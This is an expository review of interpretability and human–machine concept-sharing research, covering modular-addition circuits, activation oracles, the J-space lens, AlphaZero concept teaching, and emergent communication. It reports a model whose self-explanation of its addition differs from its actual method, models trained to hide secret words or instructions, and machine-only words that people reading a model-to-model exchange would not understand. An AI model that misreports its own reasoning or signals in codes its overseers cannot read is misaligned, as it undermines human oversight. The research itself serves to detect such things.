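Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied addition modulo 113. This works like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. To add 100 and 50, a person would get 150 and then subtract 113 to get 37. The researchers trained a small *transformer*, the kind of network behind most language models, on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network received the numbers as 113 arbitrary symbols, with no information about their order.

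At first the network memorised the sums it was trained on and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the others right. In Bennett's terms, it had moved from an extensional solution, a list of answers, towards an intensional one, a procedure for working them out. Most of this procedure had formed while the network still did poorly on new sums, so someone who watched only its answers would not have seen the procedure developing.

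The trained network treats each number as an angle. For a whole number *k*, called a frequency, it places the number *a* on a circle at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 360° × *k*/113, and stores the cosine and sine of that angle. It then combines two numbers in the way these identities describe:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

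Finally, it gives every possible answer *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is the correct sum.

One of the network's frequencies was 14, which puts neighbouring numbers about 44.6° apart. Leaving out full turns, 100 is then at 140.18° and 50 is at 70.09°. The first identity gives

(−0.768 × 0.341) − (0.640 × 0.940) ≈ −0.864,

and the second gives about −0.504. These are the cosine and sine of 210.27°, which is where 37 lies on the circle.

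With a single circle, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. On this circle, 45 is only 3.2° from the right answer, 37, and scores 0.998 to 37's 1. The network therefore used four more circles, with frequencies 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added up the scores. If all five circles counted equally, 37 would score 5 and 45 about 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network. Removing the five frequencies reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. They also replaced 433 of the 512 units in the middle layer with formulas built from sines and cosines, and the network's accuracy did not change.

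Nobody adds numbers this way, yet anyone who knows some trigonometry can follow the procedure and see why it works for sums that were not in the network's training data. People can therefore share a rationale with a machine whose solution is very unlike their own, which counts against the strong form of Bennett's claim. But this was an easy case, since mathematicians already had the concepts to describe the solution. Reverse engineering the network still took a great deal of work by hand, and Nanda and colleagues point out that larger models use more circuits to solve much harder tasks.

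### The clock and the pizza

Another network trained on the same kind of sum may learn a different procedure. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two similar transformers on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary *attention*, which lets a transformer adjust how much it takes from each part of its input. The other always gave the parts equal weight. Both learned to place the numbers on circles, but only the network with ordinary attention then added the angles, a procedure Zhong and colleagues call the "clock".

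They call the other network's procedure the "pizza", because it uses the inside of the circle. On an ordinary clock face, 10 and 3 add up to 1, as do 11 and 2, 12 and 1, and 5 and 8. The midpoints between the numbers in each pair all lie on one line through the centre, which runs from between 12 and 1 to between 6 and 7. Every other sum has its own line, so the network can average the two points and find the line nearest to the result. This requires only averages and absolute values, which are easy for a network's ordinary layers to compute, whereas the clock procedure has to multiply one input by another.

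The pizza has a weakness that the clock doesn't. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock face, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. The formula for the pizza's scores contains the same problem:

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

The clock's formula has only the second factor. When the two numbers are nearly opposite each other, the first factor is close to zero, so a pizza network gives even the right answer a low score.

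Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in the network without ordinary attention. When they restricted it to one of its circles, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula for about 75%. Its accuracy on sums rose from 32.8% with one circle to 91.4% with three and 100% with all of them, because numbers that are opposite on one circle needn't be opposite on another.

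The researchers then trained many networks with intermediate amounts of attention. Below a certain amount, the networks mostly used the pizza method, and above it they mostly used the clock method. Both kinds gave the right answer to all 3,481 possible sums, so Quine's linguist, who has only behaviour to go on, could not tell them apart. Researchers can tell them apart by examining the scores and the internal calculations.

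Many networks used neither procedure in a recognisable form. Only about 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task arranged the numbers in nearly perfect circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Others arranged them along lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. Their test for circles was strict, so some networks that failed it may have used procedures similar to the clock or the pizza. Even so, Zhong and colleagues had explained only a minority of the solutions to a very simple task.

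*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes, as its title indicates, one abstract algorithm for the task. The clock and the pizza could then be two ways of carrying out that algorithm. Knowing the algorithm might be enough to understand why the answers are right, but predicting when a damaged network would fail would require knowing the details of how it carries the algorithm out.

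A solution can also look foreign because researchers describe it in the wrong terms. Networks that multiply modulo a prime number seemed to use every frequency, with no simple pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that they looked this way because earlier researchers had used a mathematical tool suited to addition. With the version suited to multiplication, only a few frequencies stood out, and the networks turned out to convert multiplication into addition.

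The conversion uses exponents. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5 modulo 7. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, because 2 × 6 = 12 and 12 − 7 = 5. The network had seemed hard to interpret only because researchers were using the wrong vocabulary. They could correct this because they knew what task it was solving.

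### What a language model said about its own addition

Unlike the networks described so far, a language model can comment on its methods. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced the internal steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from the AI company Anthropic, as it added 36 and 59. Two paths ran in parallel, one estimating the sum and the other working out its last digit. Together these determine the answer, because the only number in the nineties that ends in 5 is 95. But when asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the method taught in school, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the one.

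"Carry the one" means the same thing in this explanation as it does in a classroom, and the explanation is a correct proof that the sum is 95. But the tracing found that the model used a different method, so the person and the model shared the words even though the explanation didn't describe how the model got its answer. Someone who believed the explanation might expect the model to add numbers of any length equally well, as the school method does, but with longer numbers the model's rough estimate could become too rough to settle the answer.

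The mismatch may arise because the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, while training rewarded any internal method that led to the right sum. Bennett worried that people would fail to notice a foreign rationale or would find it unintelligible. Here the foreign rationale was hidden by a familiar one that Grice's hearer would have accepted at once.

This example is one sum in one model, so it does not show that models' explanations of themselves are usually false. The model also gave its explanation after it had answered. When a model writes out its working first, as in a chain of thought, the written steps may contribute to the answer.

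### Several explanations of one network

Tracing a network's steps would establish its rationale only if those steps had a single correct description. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability guarantee a single description. They trained networks on Boolean functions, which are true-or-false rules such as "one or the other, but not both". The networks were small enough for them to list and test every candidate explanation.

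They examined two strategies. In the first, a researcher looks for a *circuit*, a part of the network that reproduces its behaviour, and then interprets what the circuit does. In the second, the researcher starts with a possible algorithm and looks for it in the network, checking that a change to a step of the algorithm has the same effect as a change to the matching part of the network. Neither strategy gave a unique result:

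- Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour.
- A single circuit could have several interpretations.
- Several algorithms could match the same network.
- A single algorithm could match different parts of the network's activity.

The first two are easy to see in toy cases (not theirs). If a network computes its answer twice, in separate parts, either part alone reproduces its behaviour, so both count as circuits. For interpretation, suppose a unit gives a high output only when both its inputs are high. If "high" stands for true, the unit computes "and". If "low" stands for true, the same unit computes "or", because its output is true whenever at least one input is true. Both readings fit every measurement of the unit.

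One response, which Méloux and colleagues mention, is to require an explanation to pass several complementary tests. The study of addition modulo 113 took a similar approach. It examined the weights, the individual units and the effects of removing frequencies, and all of these pointed to the same procedure. Additional tests rule out more candidate explanations, though they do not guarantee that only one will remain.

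We can also accept that several explanations are correct. The two readings of the toy unit are like Quine's rival translation manuals, and anyone who uses either one consistently will make the same predictions. The two separate circuits are more worrying, because a new kind of input might affect only one of them.

It is hard to say how far the result extends to large models. They have far more parts, and so more possible explanations, but each explanation also has to fit many more behaviors. Méloux and colleagues listed all the candidate explanations for their small networks, which nobody could do for a large model.

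### Models that describe another model's activity

Tracing circuits by hand is slow, so some researchers now train language models to describe other models' *activations*, the numbers a model's layers produce as it reads a text. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) inserted one model's activations into a question to a second model, the "oracle". The question might be whether the text expressed a positive opinion. The oracle never saw the text, so it had to answer from the activations.

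The oracles learned from about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the instructions a model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests to predict the words before or after a passage. They were then tested on models that concealed information. In one test, a model had learned to give hints about a word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method of looking inside the model. In another, a model followed hidden instructions, and the oracle identified them in 59% of cases, against 52%. The best oracles matched or beat every alternative on three of four tasks.

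Researchers could run these tests because they had planted the secrets and knew the right answers. An oracle is most useful when nobody knows the answer, but its errors are then harder to catch. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) quotes the makers of one oracle, who warn that the oracle often answers even when its confidence is low. It also cites a study in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. Asking the same question several times and keeping only answers that agree is a partial remedy, but an oracle could repeat the same mistake, so its answers need a separate check, as the explanation of 36 + 59 did.

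*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method with a check built into its training. One half of the system turns an activation into text, and the other half has to reconstruct the activation from that text. If the reconstruction is close, the text must contain much of the information in the activation. However, the two halves could in principle come to use words in their own way. A close reconstruction would then show that the second half can decode the first half's text, but not that the words have their ordinary meanings.

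### How much of a model's activity words can reach

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a more limited method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their "Jacobian lens" lists the words that an activation generally makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later. To construct it, they calculated how a tiny change to the activations *h* in a given layer would affect the final layer, and averaged the result over many positions in 1,000 texts:

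*J* = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*.

Multiplying an activation by *J* roughly estimates what it would contribute to the final layer, and the model's output step turns this estimate into a ranked list of words. The averaging picks out words that the activation tends to evoke across texts, not just in one.

For example, a model has to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in the lens, although it is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, swaps changed the answer as predicted 70% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. This is good evidence that the words in the lens often correspond to steps the model uses.

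When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reaching the top of the list in that order, so the model seems to have taken the same steps a person would. This is compatible with the study of 36 + 59, because a model could follow a familiar sequence of steps and still carry out each one in an unfamiliar way.

The directions that correspond to words account for only a small part of the model's activity. The researchers call this part the "J-space". It typically contained about 25 words at a time and never explained more than 10% of the variation in any layer's activations. In roughly the first third of the layers, the word lists were mostly unintelligible.

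The J-space accounts for a small share of the variation but can still have a large effect. The researchers split the model's representation of an unspoken step, such as "spider", into a part inside the J-space and a much larger part outside it. Swapping the part inside changed the answer as predicted in 61% of cases, while swapping the part outside did so in 28%. The 28% fell to 6% when they also prevented the change from spreading into the J-space. When they suppressed the J-space heavily, the model could hardly answer questions that needed an unspoken step, but it could still judge whether sentences were grammatical and whether a text was positive or negative. Anthropic states that most of what a language model does, including speaking fluently and recalling simple facts, does not involve the J-space.

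As a result, a model's statements about a text may not reflect how it processes the text. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked, the model identified the passage's language as French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in Spanish. In another test, the model broke lines of text at about the right width without any number appearing in the lens. Numbers appeared only when a question required it to count the characters. A model may therefore form the representation it uses for a report only when someone asks for the report. This could also explain the false account of 36 + 59, though nobody has shown that it does.

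The lens has limits that matter for shared meaning. The researchers can't make sense of some of its lists, and they don't know whether these are noise or something they fail to recognise. A list also doesn't show how its words are related. Most importantly, the basic lens can show only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary, so the idea of a "prompt injection", an instruction hidden in text to mislead a model, appears as two separate words.

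A concept that has no human name might appear as loosely related words, or not appear. Oracles and autoencoders can produce whole sentences, but they too have to use human language. Any of these methods might render what Cappelen and Dever call alien content as the nearest familiar expression, without indicating that the match is only approximate. People might have to learn such a concept from examples instead, as chess players have tried to do with concepts taken from the game-playing program AlphaZero.

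## Experiments on teaching machine concepts to people

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games or being rewarded for human-like play. According to *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, researchers could still recover many human chess concepts from the trained network's activity. But AlphaZero plays better than any person, so it may also represent concepts that people lack. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such concepts and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

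### Finding a concept that has no name

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search that explores many lines of play from each position and picks the one it rates highest. Schut and colleagues assumed that any reason for choosing this line should show in the network's activity. Some quantity in that activity should be higher along the chosen line than along the rejected ones, or lower if the plan was to avoid something, such as losing a piece.

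They represented a concept as a list of weights, *v*, with one weight for each number in a layer of the network. Let *z*⁺ be the layer's activity at some step of the chosen line and *z*⁻ its activity at the same step of a rejected line. The weights should make

*v* · *z*⁺ higher than *v* · *z*⁻

at every step, where the dot means multiplying each weight by the corresponding number and adding up the results. If a layer had only three numbers, with activity (5, 2, 1) in the chosen line and (1, 2, 3) in the rejected one, the weights (1, 0, 0) would work, because they give 5 and 1. The layers that the researchers used have 16,384 numbers, so a great many lists of weights could fit. They preferred lists in which most weights are zero, to leave out irrelevant information.

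No one can tell from such a list what the concept is. The researchers therefore looked for other positions in which the same weights separate AlphaZero's plan from the plans it rejected. They call these positions *prototypes*, and a person can try to learn the concept from them.

Many of the lists might stand for things that players already know, or fit only a single position. Schut and colleagues used two filters to remove these:

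- *Teachability.* They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of test positions. They trained this "student" on some of a concept's prototypes and tested it on others. The student learned more from prototypes than from random positions out of AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
- *Novelty.* They searched only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was 75 points ahead on the Elo scale, the standard chess rating, which is enough to score about 61% against the weaker one. They then tried to reconstruct each *v* from patterns in the network's activity, first with patterns from grandmasters' games and then with patterns from AlphaZero's own. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer match. This removed 27.1% of the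 remaining candidates.

Fewer than 2% of candidates passed both filters. The novelty filter shows only that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than grandmasters' games. A grandmaster might still know the concept but rarely have a chance to use it.

### What four grandmasters learned

Each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. The players then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers randomly chose which puzzles came before the teaching and which came after. They did not tell the players which puzzles shared a concept or describe the concepts.

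| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four improved, and their combined success rate rose from 25% to 47%. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, so the scores measure agreement with AlphaZero, not playing strength.

The study is small, and Schut and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. With results that uneven, the standard error should be at least 0.3 if the concepts are treated as independent. The gain would still be more than twice the standard error, so it is probably not just luck, but it is less certain than the published figure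 suggests.

It is also unclear what caused the improvement. All four players saw AlphaZero's solutions, so there was no control group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves, but think this is less likely with world-class players, who look for surprising ideas anyway. The researchers could have tested this by teaching some players from random AlphaZero positions, as they did with the student network.

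In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster wanted to move a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, which provokes a black pawn into advancing to h6, and then retreats to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the black king's position, which makes up for the extra bishop move. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and have the better game. If the pawn had not moved, the same sacrifice would lose. The player who studied the concept behind this puzzle solved none of the four puzzles before the teaching and two of four afterwards.

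In another puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move and later sacrifices a pawn near the white king. The grandmaster explained the queen move well, noting that it kept a black knight from a good square and protected one of White's pawns. But it is hard to say what this position has in common with the bishop manoeuvre. Schut and colleagues suggest that both involve using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term ends, but admit that this description may not capture the whole concept. They add that a truly new concept may need a new word.

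The grandmasters thus partly shared AlphaZero's rationale for particular moves, even though no one had translated the concept behind them. People can apparently understand why a plan works in several cases before anyone can say what the cases have in common, although a shared rationale would normally include a translation.

This result is encouraging, but chess makes concepts easier to share because AlphaZero and the grandmasters were playing the same game with the same goal, and both could see the whole board. Schut and colleagues found that the new concepts often combined familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. They suspect that people learn which ideas belong in which positions and so overlook other ideas that would work there. In Bennett's terms, the grandmasters already had the vocabulary and lacked only the rule. The study doesn't show whether they could have learned a concept that depended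 on something they couldn't perceive. It also doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could acquire, because the researchers selected the most teachable concepts.

### Go players after the programs

In the board game Go, far more players have had a chance to learn from machines. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. The researchers used a strong program to compare the players' chances of winning after their own moves and after the moves the program would have made. This required 58 billion simulated game patterns, or about 10,000 for each human move.

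The players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also made more moves that nobody had played before in the same situation, and these new moves became associated with better decisions. The paper suggests that the programs may have encouraged players to abandon traditional strategies and explore, but comparing earlier and later games can't exclude other causes.

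The timing does suggest that the programs played a part. Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues (2022) describe research in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* that replayed 300 years of Go games through a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, which had learned by playing itself. Human moves gradually came to match the program's more often, and the agreement rose steeply from 2017, when such a program became publicly available.

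However, a professional who memorised the openings a program plays most often would score well on all these measures without knowing why the moves were good. A move that is new to human Go may also be copied from the program. The improvement is therefore good evidence that people can use machines' moves, but weak evidence that they understand them.

### Solutions that disappeared

Brinkmann and colleagues asked whether a machine's solution would persist among ordinary people after the machine was removed. Grandmasters, by contrast, can spend hours on a position, and Go professionals can consult a program every day.

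In their 2022 experiment, people played a planning game on a network of six positions, with two arrows leading from each. Following an arrow changed the player's score by +140, +20, −20 or −100, and the player had eight moves to score as many points as possible. People who play such games tend to stop considering a path once they see a large loss on it, even if larger gains lie beyond. In half of the 800 networks this habit did little harm or even helped, and in the other half it lowered scores considerably.

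The researchers arranged the players in chains of eight. Each player watched a 15-second animation of the previous player's moves and then had 15 seconds to enter a path through the same network. Every network had two chains, one with only people and one with an algorithm as the second player. The researchers gave the algorithm the opposite bias, so it readily explored paths that began with a loss, but adjusted it to score about as well as a person. It also copied the previous player's path if that scored higher than its own. Altogether, 177 people played in 1,600 chains without knowing whether they were watching a person or an algorithm.

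In the networks where the human habit lowered scores, people who came directly after the algorithm scored about 31 points more than they otherwise would have. The next person scored about 13 points more, which could be chance, and later players had no advantage. The algorithm's solutions had higher scores on average, which encouraged people to copy them. But among solutions with equal scores, people copied about 17% fewer moves from the algorithm than from another person.

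The players didn't know who had produced a solution, so they can't have been reacting to the idea of an algorithm. Brinkmann and colleagues concluded that they were reacting to the losses in the algorithm's paths. In the chains without an algorithm, people also copied slightly fewer moves from solutions that contained large losses. The researchers had expected the algorithm to make no difference in networks where the human habit was helpful, but they found no clear evidence that its effect depended on the kind of network, which fits this explanation less well.

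### Solutions that lasted

Three years later the outcome was different. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, recruited 1,155 people for a similar game with larger networks and ten moves. A cautious player could earn at most 2,000 points, by taking a reward of 200 on every move. The largest reward, 400, was available only to players who first accepted at least three losses. The best possible score was

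(3 × −50) + (7 × 400) = 2,650.

Players saw only the links from their current position, so they couldn't see the large rewards from the start.

The researchers formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half the populations, three of the first eight players were copies of a program that had learned the game by trial and error. Players in later generations saw the average scores of five members of the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They watched this player solve four networks. Each time, they repeated the moves, tried the network on their own and received feedback. Finally, they solved four new networks, which the next generation could learn from.

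None of the 195 people in the first generation found the best strategy. Only one of the 600 people in the populations without machines found it, and four others learned it from that person. In the populations with machines, 90% of the second generation chose to learn from a machine, and at least one person in every population mastered the strategy. In nine of the 15 populations, people were still using it three generations later, after the machines were gone, but in the other six it died out. The last generation scored an average of 229 points more in the populations with machines than in those without.

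Many players could also say what they had learned. In each later generation of the populations with machines, about 30% to 50% of people wrote that one should accept losses on purpose, while almost nobody wrote this in the other populations. The players knew that what they wrote wouldn't be shown to the next generation, which had to work out the rule from the moves. This is fairly good evidence of a shared rationale, because these people could state the reason for the early losses and many could apply the strategy to new networks. The others may have copied the moves without understanding them, or just not mentioned the losses.

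### Why the outcomes differed

In both experiments, the machine's solution required people to accept losses, which they were reluctant to do, but the experiments differed in what people could pass on. In the 2022 experiment, they could pass on one path through one network, and if a player forgot or distrusted part of that path, the next player never saw it. In the 2025 experiment, they could pass on a rule that worked in every network, so a player who understood it could find a good path without remembering anyone's moves. Bennett's terms fit this difference, since people in the 2022 chains copied an item from an extensional solution, which is a list of answers, while the 2025 participants could learn an intensional solution, the rule.

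The machine's advantage was also easier to see in the 2025 study. The 2022 algorithm was about as good as a person, and the players couldn't choose whom to watch. The 2025 participants could compare scores and choose the best. They also had more chances to keep the strategy, since one successful player in a generation of eight was enough to demonstrate it to the next.

The two experiments differed in all these respects at once, so they can't show which mattered most. A simulation in the 2025 paper suggests that choosing whom to copy was important. Machines could have a lasting effect when simulated learners copied the best player they saw, but not when they copied someone at random. The benefit also required a strategy that people would rarely discover themselves but were able to pass on.

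The researchers designed the game to meet these conditions. In pilot studies, people found the simple strategies on their own but failed to learn strategies that required long, exact sequences of moves. The researchers also excluded about 9% of the networks they generated, because a cautious strategy did better on them than one that sought losses. The 2025 result therefore shows that people can preserve a machine's discovery, but not how often they would do so elsewhere.

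The discovery was also fairly familiar, since people who have saved for a house know that a loss now can bring a larger gain later. The participants had the concept but no reason to apply it, like the grandmasters who knew how to provoke a pawn move but didn't see why they should.

### New words for a model's concepts

If people have no word for a machine's concept, they can introduce one, as Cappelen and Dever suggested with "gloobish". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim proposed a way to do this with language models in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025). Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues then tested the method on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025).

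The researchers added a new word, with its own list of numbers, to Gemma's vocabulary. They collected questions, added to each a request such as "Give me a ~wrong answer", where "~wrong" stands for the new word, and paired each with a suitable reply. Training adjusted only the new word's numbers, to make these replies more probable and the model's usual replies less probable. Each word had 2,100 training examples, based on 700 questions.

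The team taught Gemma seven words this way, for concepts such as flattery, incorrect answers and single-sentence replies. They tested the words on 100 new questions and measured how much of the gap between Gemma's usual behaviour and the training examples each word closed. The average was 92%. Six of the words scored above 90%, but the word for long answers scored only 36%.

The researchers then asked Gemma what the new words meant. It had never seen definitions of them, yet it described the replies that "~wrong" called for as having "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". A model can easily make up such a description, so the researchers devised a check called *plug-in evaluation*. They replaced the new word in the request with the description and measured whether Gemma behaved the same way.

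To get longer descriptions, the researchers asked Gemma 12 questions about each word and had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, summarise the answers as an instruction. These instructions covered 83% of the distance on average. The exception was the instruction for a word that made Gemma use "like" more often, which covered only 32%, so Gemma could follow that word but couldn't explain it well.

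Plug-in evaluation can show that a description works on the model, but not that it informs a reader. The instruction for "~wrong" told Gemma, among other things, to reply with a random word or a string of characters. It covered 127% of the distance, more than the new word itself. A person who read that instruction would expect gibberish, but an incorrect answer can be fluent. To establish a translation, researchers would also have to give such descriptions to people and test whether they could predict the model's replies.

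In most of these cases people had chosen the concepts, so there was little foreign meaning to translate. A more interesting word referred to replies that a Gemini model assigned a higher probability than an ordinary reply. People can't judge this by reading, so they could use the word without being able to recognise the replies it described. Gemma gave such replies 67% of the time when the request contained the new word, compared with 28% when it contained examples instead.

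However, Gemma may have partly learned that short replies tend to be likely. When the researchers used only the word for short replies, 72% of the replies were likely, slightly more than with the word for likely replies. Hewitt and colleagues argue that Gemma wasn't just writing short replies, since only 4% of its replies were short when they asked for ones that were both likely and full of numbers. But only 24% of those replies were likely, so brevity could still explain much of the success of the word for likely replies.

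### Words that only machines understand

Hewitt and colleagues also asked Gemma for single-word synonyms of the words they had trained. For a word that meant one-sentence answers, one of its suggestions was "lack". When they asked Gemma to "give me a lack answer", the average reply shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Asked for a "lack" recipe for tiramisu, it named three ingredients and added "Repeat". The researchers call such a word a *machine-only synonym*, because it reliably affects the model but looks odd or irrelevant to people. Similarly, asking for an "unrivaled" answer made Gemma more flattering.

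Most of the synonyms had much weaker effects than the longer descriptions. The first one that Gemma offered for each word covered 25% of the distance on average, and the best covered 39%. Each new word began training with the numbers of an ordinary word, either "accurate" or "single", and some synonyms may be left over from that starting word. For the word that meant short answers, which started as "accurate", Gemma suggested "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. For the word that made it use "like" more often, which started as "single", it suggested "solitary" and "lone", which had almost no effect. A strange synonym may therefore have little to do with what the model has learned.

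Plug-in evaluation helps separate these leftovers from words that affect the model, and "lack" passed. People who know this can translate "lack" as "brief", at least roughly, and use it to get shorter replies. They still don't know why it works, so they share no rationale with the model and can't predict which other words will have hidden effects.

"Lack" also shortened replies from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never learned the new word. When the researchers asked it for "lack" answers, its median reply fell from 37 sentences to four. Gemma and Gemini both come from Google, so this doesn't show that unrelated models would respond to the word in the same way. If one of these models asked the other for a "lack" answer, a person reading the exchange would recognize the word but probably not realize that it was a request for a short answer.

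## Signals that machines produce for each other and for themselves

The word "lack", which shortens Gemma's replies, already existed in English, but machines can also develop signals from scratch. In the late 2010s, many researchers gave pairs of neural networks a shared task and a set of meaningless symbols, and studied how the networks came to use them. This field is called *emergent communication*, and many of its researchers hoped to build machines that could talk to people.

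### Codes that networks invent

The usual test is the *referential game*, based on the signalling games that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. In a version by Lazaridou and colleagues (2017), two networks, the Sender and the Receiver, get the same two photographs, say of a beaver and a bayonet. The target is marked only for the Sender, which sends a single symbol. The Receiver, which gets the photographs in random order, uses the symbol to pick one. If it picks the target, training reinforces what both networks did. At first the symbols mean nothing and the Receiver is right half the time.

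Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, repeated this game with 100 symbols and photographs of 463 kinds of object. The two networks came to represent the photographs in almost the same way as each other, with a correlation of 0.98, but their representations had a correlation of only 0.33 with the image encodings they received. Two pictures of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the original encodings and −0.27 in the Sender, while the similarity between a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94. This suggests that the symbols did not become words for the kinds of object in the photographs.

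Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the encodings with random numbers, which no longer represented any objects. The Receiver still picked the target 95% of the time. In a harder version, the two networks had trained on different photographs of the same kinds of object, which should have encouraged them to use general concepts, but they still scored 87% on the random numbers.

The networks seem to have been comparing the two inputs. When the researchers swapped the target within a random pair, the Sender's preferred symbol changed more than 99% of the time. A code with two symbols, "the target has more of X" and "the target has less of X", would work for almost any pair, whether or not a person would notice X. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) similarly suggests that networks can succeed by turning low-level details of an image into a kind of fingerprint.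 In that paper's game, the Receiver must find the target among 128 images, so comparing two is not enough.

These networks coordinate almost perfectly, but they have no word for "beaver". This may reflect the game more than machines in general, since the networks didn't need to know what a beaver is to play it. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) adds that the networks in such studies usually receive their images through a fixed vision network trained beforehand. The studies therefore show how a code relates to that network's output, but not how a code and a way of seeing might develop together.

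### Messages longer than they need to be

Bennett argued from data compression that an advanced signal could look like noise. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, found nearly the opposite in networks that could vary the length of their messages. Their Speaker network received one of 1,000 inputs and sent a string of symbols, from which a Listener network had to identify the input. Some inputs were much more common than others, as some words are in human languages, where common words tend to be short.

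In the setting most like human language, the Speaker had 40 symbols, one of which ended the message, and could use up to 30 per message. The shortest possible code would use one symbol (the end mark alone) for the most common input, two for each of the next 39, and three for each of the remaining 960. Its messages would average 2.29 symbols, weighted by how often each input occurs. Random typing would average 21.3. The networks' messages averaged 29.4, and the most common inputs had the longest messages.

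The cause was probably the Listener. Even before training, Listener networks represented these long messages more distinctly than shorter ones, and the Speaker faced no penalty for length. When Chaabouni and colleagues added one, the average length fell to 7.2 and common inputs got shorter messages. They also cite an experiment in which people preferred longer messages when they took no extra effort.

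A code can work without being compressed. Neural networks in a 2019 experiment identified more than 99% of inputs correctly, and their messages had an obvious pattern, because they repeated the same symbol far more often than chance would predict. Whether a signal looks like noise seems to depend partly on how much reason the sender has to keep it short, and not just on how capable the sender is. But networks this small and old are weak evidence about a superintelligent machine, which might have good reasons to save bandwidth.

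### Translation by matching beliefs

*Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) proposes a way to find out what the messages in an invented code mean. In one task, two cars that can't see each other have to cross a junction without colliding. The networks that drive them exchange lists of numbers, which the paper calls "neuralese". There are no parallel texts in neuralese and English, and a human driver in the same position might choose to say something different. The paper therefore treats two messages as having the same meaning if they would give a listener the same belief about the speaker's situation.

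To translate a signal *z*, they first estimate how often the network sends it in each situation *x*. Bayes' rule then gives the belief that a listener should form on receiving it:

p(*x* | *z*) = p(*z* | *x*) · p(*x*) / Σ p(*z* | *x*′) · p(*x*′),

where the sum runs over all situations *x*′. They do the same for each phrase *h* that people used in recorded games, and choose the phrase with the smallest distance

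Σ p(*x* | *z*) · log [p(*x* | *z*) / p(*x* | *h*)],

which is zero when the two beliefs are identical. (In the full method, the belief also depends on what the listener can see, and the distance is an average over many cases.)

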